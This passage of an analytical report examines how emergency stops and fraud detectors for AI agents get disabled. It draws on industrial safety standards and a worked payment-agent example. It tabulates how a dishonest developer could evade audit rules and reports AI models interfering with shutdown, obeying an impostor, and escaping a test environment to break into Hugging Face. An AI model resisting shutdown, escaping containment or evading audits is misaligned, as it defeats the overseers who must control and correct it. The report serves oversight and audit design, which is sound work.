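A developer that switches off a detector will often say that somebody is watching. People have some advantages over detectors. A clerk may know that a supplier has changed banks, or find an invoice odd for a reason nobody thought to program. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Its users also take some decisions seriously. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action.

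However, this defence fits badly with the claim that hazards are rare, because people are worst at watching for rare hazards. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, cites several studies in which people could not sustain effective attention for hours. It adds that operators come to trust systems too much when they almost never fail. Another review, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describes an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People noticed more failures when the automation failed more often, but even then they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand.

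Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

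Anthropic was promoting the automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. A clerk responsible for real money might do better, but she would have to do much better to match the detector in the example, which misses one fraud in 20. If she performed like the testers, she would miss about six in seven.

*Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers, complicates the explanation. It found that how often signallers intervened depended mainly on how well they understood the automation, and less on how reliable they thought it was. This is a reason not to apply laboratory results too mechanically, but it doesn't support the developer's defence, because the signallers who understood the automation best were also more content to leave it unmonitored.

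The developer could have the clerk review only the payments that the detector flags. With one detector, she would see about 500 a day, nearly all of them harmless, and Anthropic's testers did worst at this sort of work. She would see only eight or nine a day with three independent detectors, and have time to telephone each supplier. So a person is a more credible safeguard when the detector stays on and works well.

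### Remedies that leave some protection in place

A detector can slow an agent down instead of halting it. The payment agent might hold a suspicious payment for an hour and carry on with the rest. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer intrusions, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Slowing down helps only if there is enough time to prevent the harm. Uber's car began to slow down gradually only 0.2 seconds before impact.

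Auto mode in Claude Code makes false stops less disruptive in another way. It blocks the single action, gives the agent the reason, and lets it look for a safer method. The agent has to stop and ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The weakness is that an agent gets several attempts. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, and similar attempts would often fail for the same reason.

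Narrowing the conditions that trigger a stop can remove most false stops while still catching most hazards. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily payments go to recently changed accounts, and these include 90% of frauds. A detector that checks only those payments makes about five false stops a day instead of 500. If it catches 95% of the frauds among them, it still catches about 86% of all frauds (0.9 × 0.95). Fraudsters may adapt once they learn which payments aren't checked, so the developer has to keep measuring. The developer also has to tell customers about the narrower conditions, or the change becomes suppression.

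If the developer needs to bypass the stop, for instance because a faulty update halts every payment, it can set the bypass to expire automatically in case someone forgets to turn the stop back on. The US braking rule has a similar safeguard. Where it lets a driver switch the braking off, the system must in nearly all cases return to its default the next time the car starts. A warning light must also show whenever the system can't perform as required.

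### When disabling is defensible, and how to check

If the loss from a hazard can be measured in money, the detector is worth keeping when D × (c − s) × L is greater than F × k. Here D is the number of hazards a day, c and s are the shares caught by the detector and by its substitute, L is the loss from each missed hazard, F is the number of false stops a day, and k is the cost of each false stop. With the figures above and a clerk who catches 13.6% of frauds as the substitute, one detector is worth keeping if the average fraud costs more than about $6,100. Ignoring running costs, that threshold falls to about $3,000 with three detectors that share half their errors, and to about $90 with three independent ones. A developer that compares only one bad detector with no detector therefore leaves out the options most likely to change the answer.

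Disabling an emergency stop is defensible when its false stops do more harm than its detector prevents, no milder change would fix this, and a tested substitute can respond to the same hazard in time. The stop should also come back on at a set date unless someone decides to keep it off. A developer can make this case honestly, but it should be able to produce the evidence.

| What the developer claims | Records that would let an outsider check |
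|---|---|
| Most stops are false | Every halt over a stated period, with the later finding on whether the payment was fraudulent |
| False stops do serious harm | Complaints, late fees, hours of staff time and restart errors, each linked to a particular halt |
| A substitute covers the hazard | Results of unannounced tests with planted frauds, including the catch rate and the time taken |
| Milder changes would not work | The settings and detectors it tried, with false stops and misses for each |
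| The disabling is temporary | Who approved it, when it began and expires, and a test showing that the detector works again |

A log of halts can support the claim that most stops are false, but it doesn't show which frauds the detector missed. Sampling payments that weren't halted barely helps. If one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent and the detector misses 5% of frauds, an auditor would have to examine about two million payments to find one missed fraud. Evidence of misses has to come from planted test cases and from frauds discovered later.

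A developer that gathers its figures after an accident can choose the ones that suit it. An auditor should therefore look for an analysis written before the stop was switched off and compare it with records the developer doesn't control, such as the bank's fraud reports and the suppliers' complaints.

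## How functional safety standards treat a disabled safety function

Engineers in factories and process plants have dealt with disabled safety functions for decades, and their standards contain rules for them. Machinery standards require designers to remove the user's reasons for disabling a guard, while the standard for process plants allows a temporary bypass under strict conditions. For cars, the developer has to weigh missed stops against false ones and justify the balance. All these standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. They were written for physical equipment, and standards for AI are much newer.

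### The emergency stop button

ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, requires the button to work and take priority in every operating mode. A developer that disabled the payment agent's red button during the overnight batch would fail this requirement even if the button worked during the day. The agent would also fail the standard if its scheduler restarted the halted copies at midnight, because no start command may take effect until a person has reset the button.

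The standard also prohibits using an emergency stop, which it classes as a "complementary protective measure", in place of guards or other safety functions. A developer therefore couldn't switch off the payment detector and offer the red button instead. The stop must not weaken other safety functions either. For example, a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism, may have to stay powered after the stop so that it doesn't release the piece.

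Manual stops produce a few false stops because people sometimes press the button by accident. The standard's remedy is to make accidental presses less likely by physical means, such as a shroud around the button. A software developer could place the red button well away from the controls that clerks use every day. The developer shouldn't add an "Are you sure?" box, because the standard requires a single human action to be enough.

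For the electrical side of the stop, ISO refers designers to IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | On a machine | On the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | Revoke every copy's access to the bank and the database at once |
| 1 | Bring the parts to a controlled halt under power, then cut the power | Let each copy finish recording its current payment, then revoke its access |
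| 2 | Bring the parts to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Make every copy wait, with its access intact |

According to ISO's summary of the previous edition, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is for ordinary pauses. Category 1 probably suits the payment agent better than category 0, because a copy that halts partway through a payment can leave an invoice looking unpaid. But category 1 needs a time limit after which access ends even if payments are unfinished, or the copies could use finishing their payments as a reason to keep running.

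### Safety integrity levels and performance levels

ISO 13850 covers what the emergency stop button must do. Other standards cover how reliably a safety function must work, and the main one is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2010). It applies in any industry to safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment, and committees have based industry-specific standards on it.

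IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act only occasionally, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function doesn't work when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
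| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers usually calculate this probability from the rate at which parts break and the time between tests. Suppose a shut-off valve seizes once in 100 years on average, and only a yearly test reveals it. A seized valve then goes unnoticed for about half a year. The chance that it is stuck at a random moment is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is in the SIL 2 band. The sensor and the controller have their own failure probabilities, and the SIL applies to all three parts together.

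Few process plants need SIL 3, and a need for SIL 4 usually means that the process design should be reconsidered. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calls a function "sub-SIL" if it reduces risk by a factor of ten or less. The payment agent's detector misses one fraud in 20, so by that number alone it would be near the bottom of SIL 1. A clerk who caught only 13.6% of frauds, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, would reduce the risk by a factor of less than 1.2.

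Many machine functions work continuously or many times an hour, so a probability per demand is less useful for them. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e, based on the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. That chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level a, and between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million at level e. To claim a level, a designer also has to meet conditions on how the circuit is built and how well it detects its own faults.

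Both calculations deal with parts that fail at random, so neither scale measures the chance that somebody will disable the function. The standards call the other kind of failure systematic. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process plant standard IEC 61511, defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or documents can remove. Its examples are human errors, such as a mistake in the software. According to the standard, engineers usually can't put a number on how well a function resists such failures.

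A suppressed detector resembles a systematic failure, except that it is deliberate. If an engineer changes one line so that the payment detector writes to a log instead of triggering a halt, every server is as reliable as before, so the calculated probability of failure doesn't change. Protection therefore has to come from rules about who may change a safety function and who checks the change.

### Machinery: removing the motive

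Many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the moving parts when somebody opens a guard door. Users often defeat interlocks because they get in the way. The 2024 edition of ISO 14119, the standard for these devices, has a chapter titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". The chapter includes a procedure for designers and further measures that make defeat harder, and an annex covers users' motives. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a similar requirement for safety functions in machine controls generally.

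Much of the evidence about these motives comes from Germany. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires to study how often people defeated protective devices in metalworking plants, and why. The general questionnaire went mainly to safety inspectors and plant safety specialists, but also to other people on training courses. The 940 respondents thought that just under 37% of protective devices were disabled, permanently or temporarily.

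This figure is an estimate. The questionnaire, which the association of German accident insurers (DGUV) has published with the report, asked respondents for their opinion of the percentage, and nobody counted the guards. Safety specialists who worked in the plants gave a lower estimate than the whole group, just under a third. Later writers have sometimes treated the figure as a measurement. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for instance, said that the study had "shown" it.

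The second questionnaire covered 202 cases in which an inspector had found a defeated device or a worker had pointed one out. Because every case involved defeat, the questionnaire can't measure how common it is. According to DGUV's full text, defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or other great effort. Users most often said they wanted to work faster or see what the machine was doing. For about 30 to 40% of the machines that people had tampered with for automatic running or set-up, there was no safe way to do the job with the device in place.

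In more than two-thirds of the cases where somebody had defeated a device for a particular task, it stayed defeated when the machine returned to automatic running. Operators, the people at risk, saw less danger in this than inspectors did, rating the added danger at 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with the inspectors' 4.23. In 90% of cases somebody could quickly restore the device, for example before an inspection. The researchers warned that their sample probably over-represented visible tampering and under-represented tampering in software, which is the kind that matters for an AI agent.

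A second survey, between 2020 and 2022, used similar questions across all industries. In DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated devices, 10% permanently and 17.2% only during certain tasks. This figure is about a quarter lower than the first survey's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The first survey covered protective devices in metalworking, while the second covered machines in all industries and recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social media. In the wood and metal industries, the second survey's figure was 29.6%. More than half of its respondents thought defeat had become rarer over ten years, so there may have been a real decline, but its size can't be determined from these figures.

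German safety experts mostly blame the design of the machine when people defeat its protective devices. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most defeat to devices that don't fit the way people have to operate, set up or clean the machine. This is the reasoning behind ISO's chapter on motives. If a guard makes it impossible to find a fault, a stronger lock will only lead to more inventive tampering, and the better solution is a safe operating mode for finding faults.

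Likewise, the developer of an AI agent has less reason to switch off a detector that rarely causes false stops. An auditor could therefore ask for the number of false stops before looking for tampering.

However, the German experts also relied on managers. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, argues that supervisors are the best protection against defeat until every workplace has devices that are easy to use and hard to tamper with. The second survey somewhat supports this. Respondents whose supervisors had tolerated defeat at least once estimated that 33% of machines had defeated devices, compared with 22.9% among those whose supervisors didn't tolerate it. Supervisors can't provide this protection when managers themselves want the stop disabled, as Uber's apparently did with its one-second delay.

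### Process plants: the authorised bypass

A chemical plant can't always shut down when a pressure sensor needs repair or testing. IEC 61511 therefore allows the plant to keep running with a safety function bypassed, as long as other protection is in place. The current text is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), amended in 2017. Britain's regulator, the HSE, recognises the standard as relevant good practice when it judges whether a plant complies with the law (*Guidance for retrospective application*).

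*Safety Bypass and Override*, from the trade site Instrumentation Tools, lists the standard's requirements for a bypass. Before the bypass begins, a hazard analysis must show that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Somebody must authorise the bypass, and a key lock or password should prevent anyone else from switching it on. During the bypass, the control room must show that the function is bypassed, and a log must record its status. Operators need written instructions on what to do before and during the bypass, how to end it, and how long it may last.

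The second edition of IEC 61511 added the time limit and the duty to provide substitute protection, according to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016). Derbyshire, a safety engineer at the certification company DNV GL, expected the two requirements to force plants to define their bypasses better and pay more attention to the risk of operating with a bypass in place.

Other provisions limit what a bypass may disable. Alarms and the manual shutdown should keep working, and the plant must normally have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the valves without going through the safety controller. Under these provisions, the payment agent's developer could bypass the detector for a weekend, but the dashboard would still show each suspicion score and the red button would still cut the agent off from the bank. A single setting that disabled both the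 detector and the button would not comply.

IEC 61511 has separate rules for "forcing" a signal. An engineer does this by typing a fixed value into the controller, so that it reads normal pressure whatever the sensor measures. The equivalent on the payment agent is setting every suspicion score to zero. The standard doesn't permit forcing as a normal part of operation or maintenance. It allows forcing while the safety system is in service only if there are written procedures and access controls, and an alarm or announcement signals it.

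A developer would have trouble using these rules to justify disabling a detector just to reduce false stops. The clauses on time limits and substitute protection refer to repair and testing, not to switching off a working detector because it annoys customers. Instrumentation Tools notes that plants also use overrides for operational reasons, such as starting up, and that these need a more careful risk analysis. For example, a low-flow trip could prevent a pump from ever starting unless it is overridden. But disabling a function indefinitely would be a design change, which the plant would have to put through formal review and approval.

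### What a bypass costs

Suppose a safety function fails on 0.5% of demands when it is in service, which makes it SIL 2. The plant bypasses it for 2% of the year, or about 175 hours, with nothing else in its place. If b is the share of time in bypass and p is the probability of failure the rest of the time, the overall probability of failure is (1 − b)p + b, which gives 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.0249, or about 2.5%. About a week of bypass a year makes the function five times as likely to fail, reducing it to SIL 1 reliability.

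To stay within SIL 2, the plant could bypass the function for only about 44 hours a year. Buying better equipment would hardly help. A SIL 3 function that fails on only 0.05% of demands when active would fail on about 2% with the same week of bypass, dropping it two levels, to SIL 1.

Substitute protection makes a large difference. If the substitute catches a share s of the hazards that arise during the bypass, the formula becomes (1 − b)p + b(1 − s). With the same 2% bypass, the function stays in SIL 2 if the substitute catches at least three in four of them.

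| Use of a function that fails on 0.5% of demands in service | Overall probability of failure | Reliability band |
|---|---|---|
| Never bypassed | 0.5% | SIL 2 |
| Bypassed 2% of the time; the substitute catches 90% of hazards | 0.7% | SIL 2 |
| Bypassed 2% of the time; the substitute catches 13.6% | 2.2% | SIL 1 |
| Bypassed 2% of the time with no substitute | 2.5% | SIL 1 |
| Off during an overnight batch with 30% of the hazards | 30% | None |
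| Permanently suppressed | 100% | None |

The calculation assumes that hazards are no more common during a bypass than at other times. This is often too optimistic, because repairs and restarts are risky, and a fraudster who knew that the payment detector was off on Sunday nights would act then. If 10% of frauds happened during the 2% of the time when the detector was off, it would miss at least 10% of all frauds and would no longer reach SIL 1.

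The average can also mislead. During the bypass, the function fails every time it is needed, and someone standing next to the plant is no safer because it worked for the other 51 weeks. This is a good reason for IEC 61511 to require substitute protection during each bypass instead of only requiring plants to stay below a yearly average.

With permanent suppression, b is 1 and the quality of the equipment no longer matters. A developer could still show an auditor the original calculation of 0.5%, and every figure in it would be correct. To find the real probability, the auditor also needs to know how many hours the function was in service.

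### Cars: missed stops and false stops

Cars have no close equivalent of the bypass log, and their standards treat false braking as a danger itself. Derbyshire lists ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, among the offshoots of IEC 61508. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation comes up, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. The rating determines how strict the development process must be.

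If a fault makes a car brake hard on an open motorway, the car behind may hit it, and neither driver can do much about it. If automatic braking fails to act, an attentive driver can still press the pedal. A missed stop can therefore get a milder rating than a false stop, and a designer may reasonably limit how hard or how long the automatic system can brake. But this reasoning holds only if a driver is watching. Uber's operator was not, and neither a driverless car nor an AI agent that runs overnight without a clerk has anyone to take over.

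ISO 26262 is less useful for assessing Uber's one-second delay, because the delay was part of the software's design, not a malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation. These include both missed and false activations. As one remedy, the developer may restrict the function, for example to speeds at which it works well. The developer must then assess the remaining risk, including cases in which the restricted function no longer acts. Uber would have had to assess what would happen to a pedestrian 1.2 seconds away.

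UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, doesn't set braking limits either. It mainly requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. The developer also has to choose measurements that would show, once the product is in use, if part of the argument was wrong. An independent assessor then examines the case. A developer could still delay braking by a second to avoid false stops, but it would have to argue openly that this was safe and collect data that could show it wasn't.

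None of the three standards forbids a developer from limiting a safety function because it triggers falsely, but they require the developer to record the decision and analyze which hazards the function could miss as a result. Of the three, only ISO 26262 existed when Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg in March 2018.

### Who the standards guard against

Functional safety standards for machine guards are largely written for an honest manufacturer and a user tempted to disable the guard, so they barely cover a developer that disables its own stop. The German researchers defined defeat as making a protective device ineffective, so that somebody uses the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer didn't intend. The second condition makes no sense if the designer disabled the device. The first would still cover a manufacturer, but the remedies for defeat wouldn't apply to it.

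The older European standard for interlocks, which DGUV quotes, required that nobody be able to defeat an interlock in a simple way, meaning by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, needle, coin or key. Hidden screws and coded keys stop a factory worker from doing this, but they don't stop the manufacturer, who has the key. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent needs no such object to disable the emergency stop because it can edit the software.

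The machinery rules do bind manufacturers in one respect. DGUV explains that both manufacturers and the companies that use their machines must now prevent incentives to defeat protective devices. But this duty rests on the assumption that a manufacturer may design a guard badly and will improve it after learning why people defeat it.

The German surveys suggest that this view is too favorable to manufacturers. In 19 of the 202 cases from the first survey, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the user how to defeat the device. In ten, the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. In the second survey, 21.3% of respondents said that a manufacturer's staff had defeated a device at their workplace, and only 31.2% could definitely rule it out. Most of the situations described involved assembly, trial runs or first use, so many of these acts may have been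 temporary. In several cases, though, the machine arrived with a spare part that makes the switch register the guard door as closed. These manufacturers were helping users who wanted the guard bypassed, just as Volvo helped Uber switch off City Safety because Uber wanted it off.

The criticism is less accurate for process plants. IEC 61511 is mainly about the company that runs the plant, which can disable a safety function at any time. The developer of an AI agent is in a similar position if it hosts the agent itself. A press manufacturer has few chances to alter the machine after delivery, but the payment agent's developer can change all 2,000 copies in one night. The rules for running a plant are therefore a better model for such an agent than the rules for building a machine.

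Several of those rules would make secret suppression harder. The first edition of the IEC standard already contained most of them, and Derbyshire reports that the second edition made periodic assessment during operation compulsory.

| Requirement in IEC 61511 | What it could catch on the payment agent | How a dishonest developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment before the hazard is present, by a team with at least one senior person from outside the design team | A red button that nobody connected to the bank | Appoint a colleague who answers to the same chief executive |
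| Assessors receive all the relevant information they request | The second set of bank credentials | Keep quiet about credentials that nobody asks for |
| Review and approval of every change except like-for-like replacement | A threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.99 | Have a manager approve it |
| Procedures that keep unauthorised items out of service | An engineer's private version of the detector | Authorise the weakened version |
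| Periodic assessment during operation | A detector switched off after launch | Switch it on for the assessment |
| A comparison of how often the function has to act with the original assumptions | Halts that fall from 500 a day to five | Supply false counts |

These requirements would work well against a careless company, or against one engineer who weakens a detector without permission. They would also make suppression riskier for a dishonest company, because more people would know about it and the company would have to falsify more documents. Comparing demand rates is especially useful because a detector with a raised threshold still passes a simple test, but the number of halts falls sharply on the day of the change. The developer would have to explain the drop or falsify the count.

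But the company controls nearly every step. The standard requires a senior person from outside the design team, though that person may work for the same company. The company's audit procedures must state how independent the auditors are, but the auditors don't have to come from outside the company. A chief executive who had decided to suppress a stop could appoint the assessor, approve the change and sign the log.

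Regulators provide much of the outside check in process plants. Derbyshire writes that the British regulator looks for evidence of the independent assessment before a plant starts up. Derbyshire also expected the regulator to ask for evidence of the later assessments. An inspector who can visit and legally demand the bypass log is harder to deceive than a colleague from another department. If an AI agent's developer adopted IEC 61511 voluntarily, it would have to keep the log, but the standard wouldn't give an inspector legal power to demand it.

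## What a working stop means for a software agent

The standards for machines and process plants assume that cutting the power or closing a valve ends the hazard. A circular saw can't cut anybody once it has lost power and its blade has stopped turning. An AI agent is different because much of its work continues on other computers, such as a bank's, after the agent stops.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can remain after an agent stops, including credentials, tasks handed to other programs, queued messages, scheduled jobs, and operations that another company has prepared but not completed. To adapt one of its examples to payments, suppose a copy of the payment agent has reserved $8,000 with a payment processor and queued a message for another program to complete the payment. An operator then cancels the copy's task, revokes its credentials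 and sees its process exit. The $8,000 still goes out when the other program reads the message.

An agent may also have started other agents, or programs that keep running without it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers shutting down agents under test, proposes a shutdown controller that keeps a record of everything an agent has started. When someone orders a stop, the controller cancels that work, disables schedules, revokes access and then checks for anything that could restart. The agents must not be able to edit the record. Even with a complete record, the controller can't recover money that has already left the account.

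### Where somebody can stop an agent

Perez distinguishes six places to halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that halting it at any one of them stops it only partially. The table regroups these places and adds who could suppress each stop.

| Place | What a stop there halts | What it leaves running | Who could suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | Copies that read the instruction and obey it | Copies that ignore it, and all work already sent | The developer, by changing the model's instructions; anyone who writes text that the model reads |
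| The program that runs the model | New requests from that program | Payments in progress, queued messages and scheduled jobs | The developer, or whoever operates the servers |
| Credentials and tools | Access to the bank or the database | Accepted payments, and access through other credentials | The developer, by keeping a second set |
| The inference service, which runs the model and returns its output | New output from the model | The program, with the requests it has already issued | The developer, by switching to another model; the company that runs the service |
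| The hardware | Everything on the affected machines | Copies on other machines, and work at other companies | The developer, by running copies elsewhere; the data centre's operator |

Telling the model to stop is the weakest way to stop an agent. Perez recounts controlled experiments in which some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Models can also obey the wrong person. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop that relies on the model may therefore fail when an authorized person uses it, or allow an impostor to trigger it.

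Stopping the program is more dependable, but the program's own cancel command may not stop an action already under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the ready-made software that developers use to build the program around a model, by cancelling a run while one of its tools was working. In each framework, at least one set-up let the tool's action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. A common cause was that the framework stopped waiting for the tool but had no way to interrupt it. With this fault, the payment agent's dashboard would show a payment as cancelled even though the bank had completed it.

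Pausing for approval can fail too. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, and in all five, a different action from the same step went ahead during the pause. With real AI models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and this didn't happen. The cancellation tests used small programs written to expose the fault, so they show that late actions are possible but don't measure how common they are. Khan also wrote the software proposed as a fix, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful.

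Revoking credentials works even if the program keeps running, but only if the bank checks for revocation. Some services accept a temporary credential until it expires, even after it has been revoked. If credentials last T hours and the copies renew them at different times, the average credential has T/2 hours left when a clerk revokes them all. If the copies together make r payments an hour, about r × T/2 payments can still go out. The 2,000 copies make about 4,170 payments an hour, so roughly 2,080 would go out after the stop with one-hour credentials, and about 170 with five-minute credentials.

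A stop is safer if the bank itself refuses anything the agent sends after a set moment. In a small test by Zhu and Wang, a scheduled action still took effect in three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the agent's authority. The action did not take effect in two runs where the receiving service also rejected requests based on the old authority. The customer can also order a stop at the bank without going through the developer. If the customer tells the bank to block all automated payments, the second set of credentials is useless too.

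Halting the inference service stops the program from getting new instructions from the model. Some developers set up their programs to switch to another company's model when the usual one doesn't respond. That is sensible protection against an outage, but it would also defeat this stop. The company that runs the service may also be reluctant to act, because cutting off the developer's account could halt its other products.

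Cutting the power does little to stop an agent whose copies run in several data centres. Perez adds that it may corrupt the logs that investigators need. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, describes more selective hardware, designed by the chip maker NVIDIA, that monitors an agent from outside the computer on which it runs. NVIDIA claims that this hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary. It wouldn't stop an agent that is permitted to make payments from paying a fraudulent supplier.

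The payment agent therefore needs a stop in at least two places. Blocking payments at the bank quickly protects the money, and halting the program prevents the copies from creating more work. The developer controls the program, so the customer should control the stop at the bank.

### Five requirements that an auditor can measure

The claim that "the agent has a kill switch" is too vague to audit. The table gives five requirements that are more specific, with illustrative figures for the payment agent. In a real audit, the auditor would base the limits on the hazard and on what the developer has promised.

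| Requirement | What to measure | Limit for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Credentials that can still move money after the stop | 0 of the 2,156 on the bank's list |
| Time to stop | Time from the press to the last payment that the bank accepts | 5 seconds |
| Safe state | Payments on which the bank and the database disagree, and scheduled payments not on hold | 0 of each after 35 seconds |
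| Persistence against restart | Payments accepted before a person resets the stop | 0 in 72 hours |
| Independence from the model's cooperation | Copies cut off from the bank when the model ignores the stop | 2,000 of 2,000 within the same 5 seconds |

#### Scope

The auditor should start from the bank's list of credentials that can draw on the account, not the developer's count of copies, and require that none of those credentials can still draw on it after the stop. The developer says there are 2,000 copies, but the bank lists 2,156 credentials. Of the extra 156, 150 belong to helper agents that the copies have started, three belong to nightly jobs, and three are unexplained. A stop that reaches only the 2,000 copies covers 93% of the credentials, but this percentage is misleading because every payment could still go through a single unexplained credential if the bank sets no limit on it.

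A stop can also reach too far. If the company's payroll program uses the same bank connection as the agent, the emergency stop may also halt everybody's wages. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing authority from groups of agents, describes this error and its opposite. Cancelling everything below one agent can shut down a shared helper that still has valid work from someone else, while cancelling only within one company can miss helpers elsewhere. The stated scope should therefore also list what has to keep running. Staff who are afraid of stopping payroll will hesitate to use the emergency stop.

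An auditor may be unable to tell whether some parts of the system have stopped. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. The verdict is indeterminate if, for example, a payment processor offers no way to check whether it still has orders waiting. An auditor shouldn't count "indeterminate" as a pass, or a developer could hide work with the supplier that discloses the least. Separate reports can also mislead, because the agent's program can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the processor that it has received nothing, while a payment is in transit between them.

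#### Time to stop

An auditor should time the stop from the button press until the bank accepts the agent's last payment. At the normal rate of 1.16 payments a second, the agent sends about six payments in five seconds.

In an emergency, however, the copies may make payments faster than normal. If the bank lets each copy make ten payments a minute and a fault drives all 2,000 copies to that limit, about 1,670 payments go out in the same five seconds. The possible loss is roughly the highest payment rate multiplied by the time to stop and the size of a payment. The developer can reduce it by making the stop faster or by asking the bank for a lower limit, which also limits losses before anyone presses the button.

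The five seconds don't include the time it takes somebody to notice the problem, which can be much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch without realising that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and identified its agents as the likely source the next day, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. Even a perfect emergency stop at OpenAI wouldn't have helped during that time, because nobody there knew to trigger it.

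Staff may also notice something odd and still not stop the agent. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the same type of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. At the payment agent's normal rate, a nine-day delay would let through 900,000 payments, compared with six in the five seconds the audit measures. An auditor should therefore report detection time separately, and ask who receives the alerts and what would make that person press the button.

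#### Safe state

The payment agent is in a safe state when no more money can leave, the database records every payment that did leave, and the bank is holding all scheduled payments. If the database entry normally follows the bank transfer by 20 seconds, then at 1.16 payments per second, about 23 payments have been sent but not yet recorded at any moment.

A category 1 stop lets the copies record these payments before they shut down. It would cut off access to the bank within five seconds but let the program write to the database for another 30 seconds. Only the part of the program that records completed payments should keep this database access, because if the model could still edit the database, it could change suppliers' account numbers during those 30 seconds.

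Restarting is also risky because the agent may repeat actions it has already completed. When Khan resumed paused runs, two of the frameworks did this because they went back to the start of the step. Three others kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. If the payment agent repeated all 23 half-finished payments after a reset, it would pay 23 suppliers twice. The definition of the safe state should therefore require comparing the bank's records with the database before anyone resets the stop.

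Developers publish little about how their agents recover or roll back actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) looked for descriptions of recovery or rollback in 63 public artifacts about agents, including some research papers. It found a clear description in two and a partial one in 38. The systems may have undisclosed controls, so these figures don't show how many agents can recover safely. But an auditor will usually have to get the definition of an agent's safe state from the developer, or write one.

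#### Persistence against restart

Operators of large systems often run a supervisor program that restarts anything that has crashed. If it checks once a minute and treats a halted copy as a crashed one, it could restart all 2,000 copies within about a minute of a successful stop, just by working as designed. A job scheduled for midnight or a backup data centre could also restart them.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not keep it stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that NVIDIA's software for running agents issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when somebody restarts an agent's environment. This protects against a thief who has copied the old credentials, but a restarted payment agent would have valid new ones. Deleting the environment is more final, because a frozen agent then can't resume. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction between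 ending an agent's session and removing its identity. After its session ends, an agent may still be registered, and other systems may still trust it.

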